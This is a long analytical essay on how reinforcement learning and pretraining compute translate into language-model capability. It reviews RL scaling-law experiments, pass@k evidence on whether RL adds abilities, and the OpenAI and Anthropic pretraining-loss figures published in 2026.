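Part of Ord's argument does not depend on the slopes. Scaling up RL added little to total training compute only while RL was a small share of it. The table shows how each tenfold increase in RL compute changes the total, with pretraining compute fixed at 1.

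| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. With about 9% more training compute, OpenAI achieved an improvement that would otherwise have required three times as many tokens in every answer. Grok 4 appears to have reached the start of the third row.

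Whether that third step is worth taking depends on how much people use the model. The step takes nine times the pretraining compute. By Ord's ratio, making answers three times as long would give the same improvement, but would add twice the compute otherwise needed to serve the model. More RL is therefore the better choice if serving would otherwise take over 4.5 times the pretraining compute during the model's lifetime. If better methods have doubled the RL slope, a tenfold increase in RL is worth a tenfold increase in tokens, and the threshold falls to about the same amount of compute as pretraining. A popular model could justify another large increase in RL, though the one after that would take ten times as much compute again.

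In October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from RL that uses little compute, and in the later version "another jump or two". Epoch AI's index has risen steadily since then, but the companies could also have used larger base models, better methods and more inference compute, so the rise is not a clean test of his forecast.

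## Controlled experiments on scaling reinforcement learning

Other researchers have run RL experiments in which they controlled and published the compute and training methods, which OpenAI's charts omit. These researchers used models much smaller than frontier models, but they could change one variable at a time.

### The saturating law

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips to study how RL on mathematics problems responds to compute. Most of their runs started from the same model with 8 billion parameters. They kept 1,000 problems out of training. After every 100 updates, the model attempted each of these problems 16 times, and they recorded the average pass rate. The results fit an S-shaped curve:

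R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the pass rate before RL. A is the RL ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B determines how steeply the curve rises around that point. These values apply only to one starting model and one set of training problems.

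The table uses invented values: R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, C_mid = 1,000 GPU-hours and B = 1.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate | Gain from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.4% | – |
| 100 | 23.6% | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 16.4 points |
| 10,000 | 56.4% | 16.4 points |
| 100,000 | 59.6% | 3.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 60.0% | 0.4 points |

The two tenfold increases in compute around the curve's midpoint add 16.4 points each. The next adds 3.2 points and the one after that only 0.4, although 40% of attempts still fail. The best recipe in the real experiments had a fitted ceiling of 61%, so its curve also flattened well below a perfect score.

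This curve has a very different shape from the pretraining law. Near the ceiling, each tenfold increase in compute in the example removes about nine-tenths of the remaining gain, whereas a tenfold increase in the earlier pretraining illustration removed only a fifth of the remaining loss. RL on a fixed set of problems gets most of its gain from a few tenfold increases, while pretraining improves more slowly over a much longer range. Khatri and colleagues' best recipe had a B of about 2, which concentrates the gain further. At that value, 98% of the gain comes between a tenth of C_mid and ten times C_mid.

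### Which choices raise the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues compared many versions of the training method and estimated how each affected the ceiling and the speed of approach.

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | ceiling rose from 52% to 61% |
| Newer loss functions (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | higher ceiling |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | slower start, higher ceiling |
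| Larger batches | slower start, higher ceiling |
| Writing new attempts while the weights are still updating | faster, similar ceiling |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | little difference |

The first row concerns a rounding problem. One program generates the model's attempts and another updates its weights, and small numerical differences between them produce slightly different probabilities for the same token. RL is very sensitive to this mismatch. Low numerical precision partly caused the 52% ceiling, but researchers who saw only that ceiling might have concluded that the model could learn no more.

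Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into the ScaleRL recipe. They then reversed one choice at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Most of these runs reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they approached it, so several of the improvements seem to protect against the same problems. Repeated runs of the full recipe gave a margin of error of about 2 points for a fitted ceiling.

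Some RL methods that performed best at low compute fell behind as compute increased. A company that picks its method from short trials could therefore choose one with a low performance ceiling and mistake its plateau for a limit of RL itself.

### How far the predictions reach

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and used it to predict the next 50,000. The later results stayed close to the prediction. In a second run, on Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours tracked the results up to 45,000. These forecasts are useful, but they reach only two to three times the compute used to fit them. OpenAI, by contrast, forecast GPT-4's pretraining loss from models that used up to 10,000 times less compute.

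The main tests also used held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on AIME 2024, a separate competition, rose steadily too. With small training batches, however, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising. Steady improvement on problems similar to the training set can therefore overstate a model's gains on other problems.

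The scale is also far below the frontier. A GB200 GPU can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Even at 30% utilization, which is high for RL, 100,000 GPU-hours come to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4's RL.

### Straight lines and plateaus

Many RL runs end before any plateau appears, and researchers often fit them with a simpler, log-linear law:

R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C/C_ref)

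Here b is the gain for each unit increase in the logarithm of compute, and C_ref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score. This law has no ceiling. In the invented example above, someone who stopped at 10,000 GPU-hours would have seen two equal gains in a row. Extending that trend in a straight line would predict 72.7% at 100,000 GPU-hours, 13 points above the true value.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both laws in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted each law to the first 200 updates, then continued training to update 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both laws fitted the first 200 updates very well and were almost indistinguishable over that range.

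After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with added coding problems bent towards a plateau. Cheng and colleagues write that the plateau is usually far beyond most research budgets, but one of their two runs began to flatten within twice the fitted compute. Predictions up to that point were reliable for mathematics and average scores, but less reliable for coding and planning.

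Their fits show that a short run provides little information about where performance levels off. For the second run on LiveCodeBench, the fitted ceiling was 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted updates. For the mathematics run on the same benchmark, the fit put the ceiling at 100% and the midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours, which means the data did not determine either value.

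The slopes are better established. On AIME 2024, the log-linear fits give gains of about 13 points per tenfold increase in compute for the mathematics run and 22 for the run that added coding problems. Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts, about 16 points, lies between them. The run with coding problems had about a tenth more problems and a slope two-thirds steeper, which is another reason not to treat any single slope as a property of RL in general.

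Cheng and colleagues also cite Meta's report that training scores for its model Muse Spark rose log-linearly with the number of RL updates. Steady gains can last even longer in other kinds of RL. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained agents from scratch to play two games. The agents' Elo ratings, a measure also used to rank chess players, rose by 224 points per tenfold increase in compute in one game and 241 in the other, and the trend held in a run with 100 times more compute. At those rates, an agent beats one trained with a tenth of its compute about four times in five.

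Part of the difference between lines and plateaus comes from the choice of measure, because a pass rate has a maximum and an Elo rating doesn't. When Zheng and colleagues used the average game score instead, their predictions failed. They also found that in one game, the best model size shrank as compute grew during part of training, and they doubt that every RL task has a scaling law.

### Strategy selection

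There are two theoretical accounts of the S-shaped curve. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) models RL training as a system that settles into an equilibrium, which is the curve's ceiling. Cheng and colleagues instead divide each answer into two stages. The model first chooses a strategy, such as testing every case or simplifying the algebra, and then carries it out. RL makes a strategy more likely if it leads to correct answers on the training problems.

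The model improves slowly when few attempts use a valid strategy, because it has few successes to learn from, and when nearly all do, because few failures remain to correct. It improves fastest in between, which produces the S shape. Cheng and colleagues prove that both the S-shaped law and the straight line closely approximate this process over a limited range of compute, so a good fit over such a range can't show whether a plateau is near. The proof covers only a simplified case with one training problem and a fixed set of strategies.

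The theory also predicts that RL can leave a model unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Suppose a base model uses algebra on 50% of its attempts at a new problem, exhaustive search on 30% and geometry on 20%. If the most relevant training problems reward algebra and search equally, then in the theory's limiting case RL removes geometry and keeps the other two in their original proportion, at 62.5% and 37.5%. This helps if algebra or search solves the new problem. If only geometry does, the trained model always fails, whereas the base model would find the solution within 16 attempts 97% of the time.

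To look for this effect, Cheng and colleagues had a language model classify the strategies in 16 answers per question, before and after RL. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may be new, or they may be ones the base model uses too rarely to show up in 16 answers.

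### Whether RL adds abilities

Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, to test whether RL does more than select among a base model's existing abilities. Pass@1 measures a model's reliability, and pass@k with a large k measures how many problems it can solve at all.

Pass@1 and pass@128 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 50% of attempts and another on 2%, and RL changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%. Average pass@128 falls from 96% to 50% because the trained model never solves the second problem, which the base model had about a 92% chance of solving at least once in 128 attempts.

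Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RL-trained models did better than their base models in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning when given one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as attempts increased into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

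A model with hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. Coding tests, which are hard to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern. Luck is a greater concern on other benchmarks. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the base model solved 100% of GPQA Diamond within 1,024 attempts, but the test is multiple-choice, so this is weak evidence of the model's knowledge of science.

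Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, did extend the range of problems the student model could solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that the RL methods of the time did not create new reasoning abilities, but they left open whether RL with more compute or better exploration could.

Nvidia researchers used a method called ProRL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for about 2,000 updates, longer than in earlier experiments. They reported that the model learned solutions beyond the base model's range. The gains were clearest on tasks where the base model did poorly, such as letter-grid puzzles.

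*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) started from a version of ProRL that had itself plateaued after 3,000 updates, and compared continuing with the same 16 attempts per problem to continuing with 512.

| Training | Extra time (64 GPUs) | Mathematics | Coding | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 3,000 updates | – | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| Continued with 16 attempts | 134 hours | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
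| Continued with 512 attempts | 174 hours | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the plateau came from the training method rather than a fundamental limit of RL. Their result supports this, but the restart used about 11,000 additional GPU-hours to gain only 1 to 2 points. The result also fits the ScaleRL finding about large batches, because each update with 512 attempts per problem used eight times as many attempts in total.

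*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides stronger evidence that RL can teach new abilities. Before RL, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test problems in a family of puzzles called Manufactoria-HAS, with 128 attempts at each. After several stages of RL, it solved all of them. Since all 12,800 earlier attempts failed, the model's average success rate before RL was probably below 1 in 4,000, so RL can't have caused the change by making an already common strategy more frequent.

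Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems that needed 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. They then trained the models with RL on problems of different lengths.

On problems of the lengths seen in pretraining, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42%. RL on much harder problems worked less well because the model almost never solved them. These results suggest that RL extends a model's abilities when the training problems are just beyond what it can do reliably. Yue and colleagues mostly tested standard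 mathematics and coding, which pretraining already covers well.

Results from 2026 mostly fit this picture:

- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got right only after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the early gain came from better formatting, but 2,000 further updates raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even when graders ignored the format.
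- In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher gave a little help on problems that the model had always failed. Once some attempts succeeded, RL could reinforce them, and pass@256 improved more consistently than with ordinary RL.
- Cheng and colleagues found changes in both directions. RL on mathematics lowered their Qwen model's pass@1024 on AIME 2024 from 90% to 83%, but raised it from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved.

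The AIME figure in the last study is weak evidence of lost ability because it depends on two questions that the base model had answered correctly three times and once, respectively, in 1,024 attempts. On AIME 2025, the same training raised pass@1024 by the same amount.

Reliability and ability are also harder to distinguish on long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL improves simple steps that a model can already do, which lets it complete combinations that were previously out of reach. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 27,000 attempts. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the task on 36% of attempts. To the user this looks like a new ability, even though RL taught the model no new step. Frontier developers increasingly train models for long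 tasks, so making steps more reliable could matter a great deal to them.

### How the ceiling depends on the base model

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much pretraining RL needs. They put the same kind of arithmetic problem in a new setting and varied how often simple examples of that setting appeared in pretraining. RL failed to carry the skill over to the new setting when these examples made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but succeeded even on the longest problems when they made up 1%.

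Khatri and colleagues saw the effect of a stronger base model at a larger scale. Llama 4 Scout uses 17 billion parameters for each token and has many more in total. With the ScaleRL recipe, its performance ceiling was much higher than that of the 8-billion-parameter model, and it passed the smaller model's final score with a sixth of the RL compute. The two models also differ in architecture, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining compute.

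Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, isolated that effect by using chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, trained them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied RL to chess puzzles. They ran RL from 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining. A simple law described the results:

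R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C_RL − log C_ref)

R is the puzzle score after C_RL FLOP of RL. The first term is the score at a reference amount of RL, C_ref, and depends only on the pretraining loss L. The second term is the gain from additional RL, and its slope g depends on the number of parameters N and pretraining tokens T.

Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL. At the largest amount of RL compute, ranking the models by pretraining loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by score, with a correlation of 0.99. Models pretrained on more tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The smallest model in the RL comparison had enough data to fit a full S-shaped curve, and for that model pretraining loss also predicted the score at which the curve leveled off.

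Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied RL to 14 checkpoints of a language model with 1 billion parameters, saved after pretraining on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. The checkpoints were all the same size, so model size can't explain the result. *Learning from Less* (2026) also cites experiments on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in which larger models learned more from each RL example.

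These findings link the two explanations of the slowdown, because a stall in pretraining can look like poor returns from RL. In the invented example, increasing RL tenfold from 10,000 GPU-hours adds 3.2 points, while a better base model that raises the ceiling from 60% to 70% adds 9.1 points with no additional RL.

In the chess experiments, the best share of compute for RL grew with the total budget, rising from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A company that moves compute from pretraining to RL as its budget grows may therefore be dividing it sensibly, and a pause in pretraining growth need not mean that pretraining has stopped working. But even at the top of that range, pretraining took about two-thirds of the compute, a larger share than xAI appears to have given it for Grok 4.

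Nobody has published a similar comparison at frontier scale. The chess and arithmetic models each learned one narrow subject, and their pretraining data closely matched the tasks used for RL, which probably makes pretraining loss a better predictor than it would be for a general model. The ceilings also apply only to a fixed set of problems, whereas frontier developers keep adding harder ones. That may be one reason the gains from o1 to o3 stayed steady over four tenfold increases in RL compute, a much longer rise than the ScaleRL curve allows.

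## Comparing models by pretraining loss and capability

Outsiders could not compare frontier models at equal pretraining loss until late 2026, because no company had published its losses. On 22 November, OpenAI released figures going back to GPT-3.5, and on 4 December, Anthropic released figures going back to Claude 1. If two models from one company have the same loss, they began their later training from about the same level, so any large difference in capability between them must come from RL, longer reasoning or something else that followed pretraining.

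### How the companies measured loss

OpenAI tests its base models on a fixed set of internal code, which it keeps out of training. It has tracked loss since at least 2019 and has used internal code for every model from GPT-3.5 onward, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Public benchmark questions often end up in the web pages that models train on, so a high score may reflect memorization. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* gives this as the reason the GPT-4.5 team relied on private code instead.

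Kaplan stresses that loss does not depend on RL. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI found that writing out a chain of thought does not lower a model's perplexity, so loss does not capture the benefit of longer reasoning either.

There is some evidence that loss is a good summary of what pretraining has achieved. Du (2024) tested language models on 12 data sets and found that loss predicted performance regardless of a model's size or the amount of its training data. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold. The models were much weaker than those OpenAI and Anthropic compare, and nobody has published a similar test on frontier models.

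Anthropic measures loss on its own code and in its own units, so its figures are not comparable with OpenAI's. For example, a total loss of 270 nats on 1,000 characters of code is 0.27 per character, but 0.90 per token if a tokenizer splits the code into 300 tokens. Some code is also easier to predict than other code. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss of 0.279 therefore do not indicate which base model is better. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves.

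### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan's post lists losses alongside scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table takes these figures from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the post by the Chinese technology site 机器之心. The last column gives public ECI scores as of late 2025 from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. These are slightly lower than Epoch's later scores. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

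| Model | Release | Loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

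From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points on AECI and 18 on the public index, while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o1 but scored about 5 points less. That gap is probably real, because Epoch's uncertainty range for o1 (139.9 to 143.8) lies entirely above its range for GPT-4.5 (131.4 to 139.3). The two indices never differ by more than about 2 points for these models, so the result does not depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks.

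The identical losses of GPT-4o and o1 also support SemiAnalysis's report that the two share a base model. The slightly lower loss of o3 is consistent with some extra training on newer text.

Holding loss constant removes the effect of better pretraining, but the 22-point gain still combines the effects of RL, inference compute and better supervised training.

OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and November 2024 without making it a reasoning model, and its public ECI score rose by only 1.5 points. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, also not a reasoning model, gained 3 to 4 points over its predecessor, although Epoch's range for it includes no gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which introduced extended thinking, added about 7.5 points more. The large gains at constant loss thus came with reasoning, which combines RL with longer answers, while ordinary post-training improvements seem to have contributed much less.

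The table also allows a rough comparison of the gains from RL and pretraining compute. OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and the AECI score rose by 6.5 points. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the score rose by 10 points. If GPT-4.5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and GPT-4o took between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25, pretraining compute grew 6- to 30-fold, a gain of 7 to 13 points per tenfold increase.

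A tenfold increase in pretraining compute therefore seems to have helped at least as much as a tenfold increase in RL compute. But the RL increase was far smaller in absolute terms. Even if o3's RL took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, near the high end of outside estimates, GPT-4.5 needed more than ten times that amount on top of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Better methods and tasks may have contributed to the gains in both comparisons, so neither rate measures the effect of compute alone.

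### GPT-4.5 and the pretraining trend

GPT-4.5 is the only OpenAI model released in this period with a much larger pretraining run, so its results help test whether limited pretraining compute explains the slowdown. If its improvement fell short of the trend, the slowdown came from poor returns from pretraining as well as a lack of compute.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* (tmychow, 2025) used Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark performance changes with pretraining compute. Meta released eight text-only versions within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Because the releases were so close together, tmychow assumed that training methods had hardly changed between them, so differences in benchmark scores should mostly reflect pretraining compute. Tmychow then extended the trend to GPT-4.5, which used an estimated ten times GPT-4's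 compute. GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as the trend predicted.

A second version, which started from GPT-4's actual performance and predicted the improvement from there, gave a very similar result. It allowed for better methods by assuming that a given amount of compute became four times as effective each year, so a tenfold increase in actual compute over two years became a 160-fold increase in effective compute.

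A commenter noted the analysis's main weakness, which is that GPT-4.5 could have matched the trend even with a disappointing base model, because the training done after pretraining had become more effective since GPT-4 and perhaps more closely aimed at these benchmarks. Only access to the base models could settle the question.

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.876 for GPT-4.5. The second drop, of 0.034, was less than half the first, but the increase in compute was probably smaller too. OpenAI never disclosed how much compute GPT-3.5 used, so it is unclear how much smaller. The table shows how the comparison changes with two assumptions. It takes GPT-4's compute as 2 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4.5's as 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

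| Assumed compute for GPT-3.5 | Fall per tenfold increase, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Fall per tenfold increase, GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP (same as GPT-3) | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| 3 × 10^24 FLOP (ten times GPT-3) | 0.097 | 0.029 |

Returns decline by about a third in the first row, which is not far from an ordinary scaling curve. They decline by about 70% in the second, which would be disappointing, especially since better methods should have helped GPT-4.5. The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may also hide part of GPT-4.5's improvement.

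The benchmark evidence favours the view that GPT-4.5 was roughly on trend. The loss data neither confirm nor refute that view, but they do rule out the strongest claim about pretraining, that larger runs no longer produce better base models. OpenAI's larger run produced a better base model as measured by pretraining loss, which later training cannot affect.

### Pretraining progress from 2023 to 2025

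The loss of OpenAI's other releases hardly improved, falling from about 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 0.902 for o3 in April 2025. thezvi observes that the loss still differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress over that time came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models.

Raschka reads the same chart as evidence that pretraining never reached a plateau. The two readings are compatible because OpenAI could train a base model with a lower loss, as it did with GPT-4.5, but kept building its main products on a smaller one that was cheaper to run. The chart shows the losses of models OpenAI chose to release, so it is an imperfect guide to how quickly the company's pretraining research was advancing.

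Anthropic's losses fell more steadily at first, from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a drop of about 0.027 a year. The next two Sonnets did not lower the loss further. From mid-2024 to mid-2025, it fell by only about 0.012, according to 机器之心. Pretraining progress therefore slowed at both companies, though earlier and more severely at OpenAI.

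This supports the first explanation for the lull in benchmark records between GPT-4 and early 2024, when OpenAI had the leading model and released no clearly better base model. It does not establish whether compute was the limit. GPT-4.5 suggests that more pretraining compute would have produced a better model, but a different choice of base model might have too.

Benchmark progress was fast in 2024 and 2025 even though pretraining progress was slow. The pretraining losses support nostalgebraist's claim that OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 came from RL for reasoning. Capability improved faster while the base model stayed the same, so faster progress in pretraining cannot have been the cause.

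Diminishing returns from RL explain very little in this period. Models gained 22 points in eleven months with almost no help from pretraining, which would be unlikely if returns from RL were too poor to sustain progress. The gain from o1 to o3 was smaller than the gain from GPT-4o to o1, but the earlier step also introduced long reasoning. The single step after it is too little evidence to establish how quickly returns were shrinking.

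A study of open-weight models found a more even balance. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, collected 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and measured the loss of each one's base model. A simple linear formula then predicted the ECI score from that loss and the model's release date:

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

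The coefficient c measures how quickly scores rise over time among models with equally good base models. It was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so Ivanov concludes that progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast as overall progress (confidence interval 35% to 75%).

The formula fits well, with an R² of 0.90, but c includes everything other than loss, such as training on answers from stronger models. The 52% comes from comparing a trend among all 19 models with a trend among only the record-setters, so the remaining 48% is not an exact measure of pretraining's share. Still, both stages appear to have contributed substantially. At OpenAI, by contrast, nearly all the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 happened at a fixed loss.

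### The faster fall in 2026

Pretraining progress then sped up sharply. Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's 13 published models, and the fit placed the breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterward, or 7.1 times as fast. Their estimate of the speedup is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives a range of roughly 4 to 10 times.

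By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached a loss of 0.761. This means the base model typically assigned a probability of 47% (the geometric mean) to the correct next token, up from 37% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4. An unreleased OpenAI model, which METR left out of the fit, had a loss of 0.732. That is about two months ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at the 2026 pace, so it does not indicate a renewed slowdown.

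The average for the earlier years understates the stall. A fall of 0.022 a year adds up to about 0.08 between 2022 and early 2026, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about that large by itself. OpenAI's main models therefore improved much more slowly than 0.022 a year for most of the time between GPT-4 and the breakpoint.

The chart places models by release date, which can make the acceleration look sharper than it was. OpenAI kept using GPT-4o's base model long after training it, and better pretraining methods could have accumulated meanwhile without appearing in a released model. Once OpenAI changed base models, several years of improvement would have shown up within months. The loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI's research advanced steadily at that rate, late releases could account for much of the apparent sevenfold acceleration, but outsiders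 cannot tell how much without losses for unreleased models from 2024 and 2025.

The timing also casts doubt on Nesov's view that OpenAI moved to a new base model with GPT-5.2. thezvi finds that GPT-5.2's loss is close to GPT-4's and sees the improvement beginning with GPT-5.3. Either the new base model arrived one version later than Nesov thought, or GPT-5.2 had a new base model that was hardly better at predicting OpenAI's code.

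On thezvi's reading, GPT-5.5 had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4.5. But GPT-5.5 Pro, the version with the most inference compute, scored more than 20 ECI points higher. OpenAI's main series therefore took until April 2026 to return to the pretraining level of February 2025, but it gained a great deal from later training and longer reasoning in the meantime.

Anthropic's curve turns less sharply. Its loss fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 that autumn, or between 0.02 and 0.03 a year. This is about twice the rate from mid-2024 to mid-2025 but close to the rate in 2023 and early 2024, so the released models show only a return to the earlier pace. Including Anthropic's best internal model, which reached 0.225 in November, raises the rate since April to about 0.043 a year, which suggests that pretraining progress became faster than before.

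### Whether the shape is a measurement artefact

According to thezvi, Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. The main reasons for doubt are the tokenizer, the small amount of test data, and the use of code as the test.

OpenAI changed the tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, from cl100k to o200k, which has about twice as many tokens in its vocabulary. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. In the earlier example, errors totaling 270 nats over 300 tokens gave a loss of 0.90. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 291 tokens, 3% fewer, the loss rises to 0.93 even though the model predicts the code just as well. It is not clear that OpenAI corrected for this effect.

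With the invented figure of 3%, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be about 0.877 on GPT-4's scale. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would be 0.033 instead of 0.006, as large as GPT-4.5's apparent improvement. The pace before 2026 would rise to about 0.03 a year, and the acceleration would shrink from seven times to about five. An uncorrected change of tokenizer could make the stall look worse than it was, but it could not produce the fall in 2026. It also does not affect the comparison between GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which all come after the change.

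OpenAI acknowledges that it has only a small amount of held-out data. All the models predict the same files, though, so much of the luck in how easy those files are cancels out when the models are compared. Random error is also unlikely to lower the loss in one model after another. But a small sample may still be unrepresentative and exaggerate progress in the kinds of code it contains.

Ord's more specific criticism is that OpenAI measures loss on code, while recent models are trained with more emphasis on code. A model could therefore get much better at predicting OpenAI's files without improving equally at history or medicine. The fall in loss would then be real but would overstate general progress in pretraining.

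Ivanov tested whether the choice of text affected the results for the 19 open-weight models. The analysis used three mixtures (web pages, code and miscellaneous text), each made up of three data sets newer than the models' training data, and adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers. Losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and each mixture gave almost the same estimate of progress at a fixed loss.

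This makes it less likely that code badly distorts the ranking of models. It does not fully answer Ord, because two measures can rank models in the same order while one falls much faster than the other. The correlations were also weaker for some individual data sets, and OpenAI may have changed its training mixture more than the developers of open-weight models did.

Other training choices can change the loss without changing the finished model. Kaplan's examples, as 机器之心 relays them, include how developers shrink weight adjustments near the end of pretraining and the use of training objectives besides next-token prediction. Either could raise the loss without harming the model after RL. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be arbitrarily capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to some tokens that do occur.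 If OpenAI changed any such practice in early 2026, that could explain part of the fall.

Anthropic's figures are the best available check for a purely technical error in OpenAI's. They come from a different company and different code, and they too fall faster in 2026 than in the year from mid-2024. But the speedup is much smaller. Anthropic also tests on code, so both curves could have the bias that Ord describes. It is reasonable to accept that pretraining improved faster in 2026, but to treat the sevenfold figure as specific to OpenAI's measurements.

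### Why capability did not speed up as much

ECI scores have not accelerated by nearly the same factor as OpenAI's pretraining loss. 机器之心 reports that METR takes this as a sign that a given change in one measure does not consistently correspond to the same change in the other.

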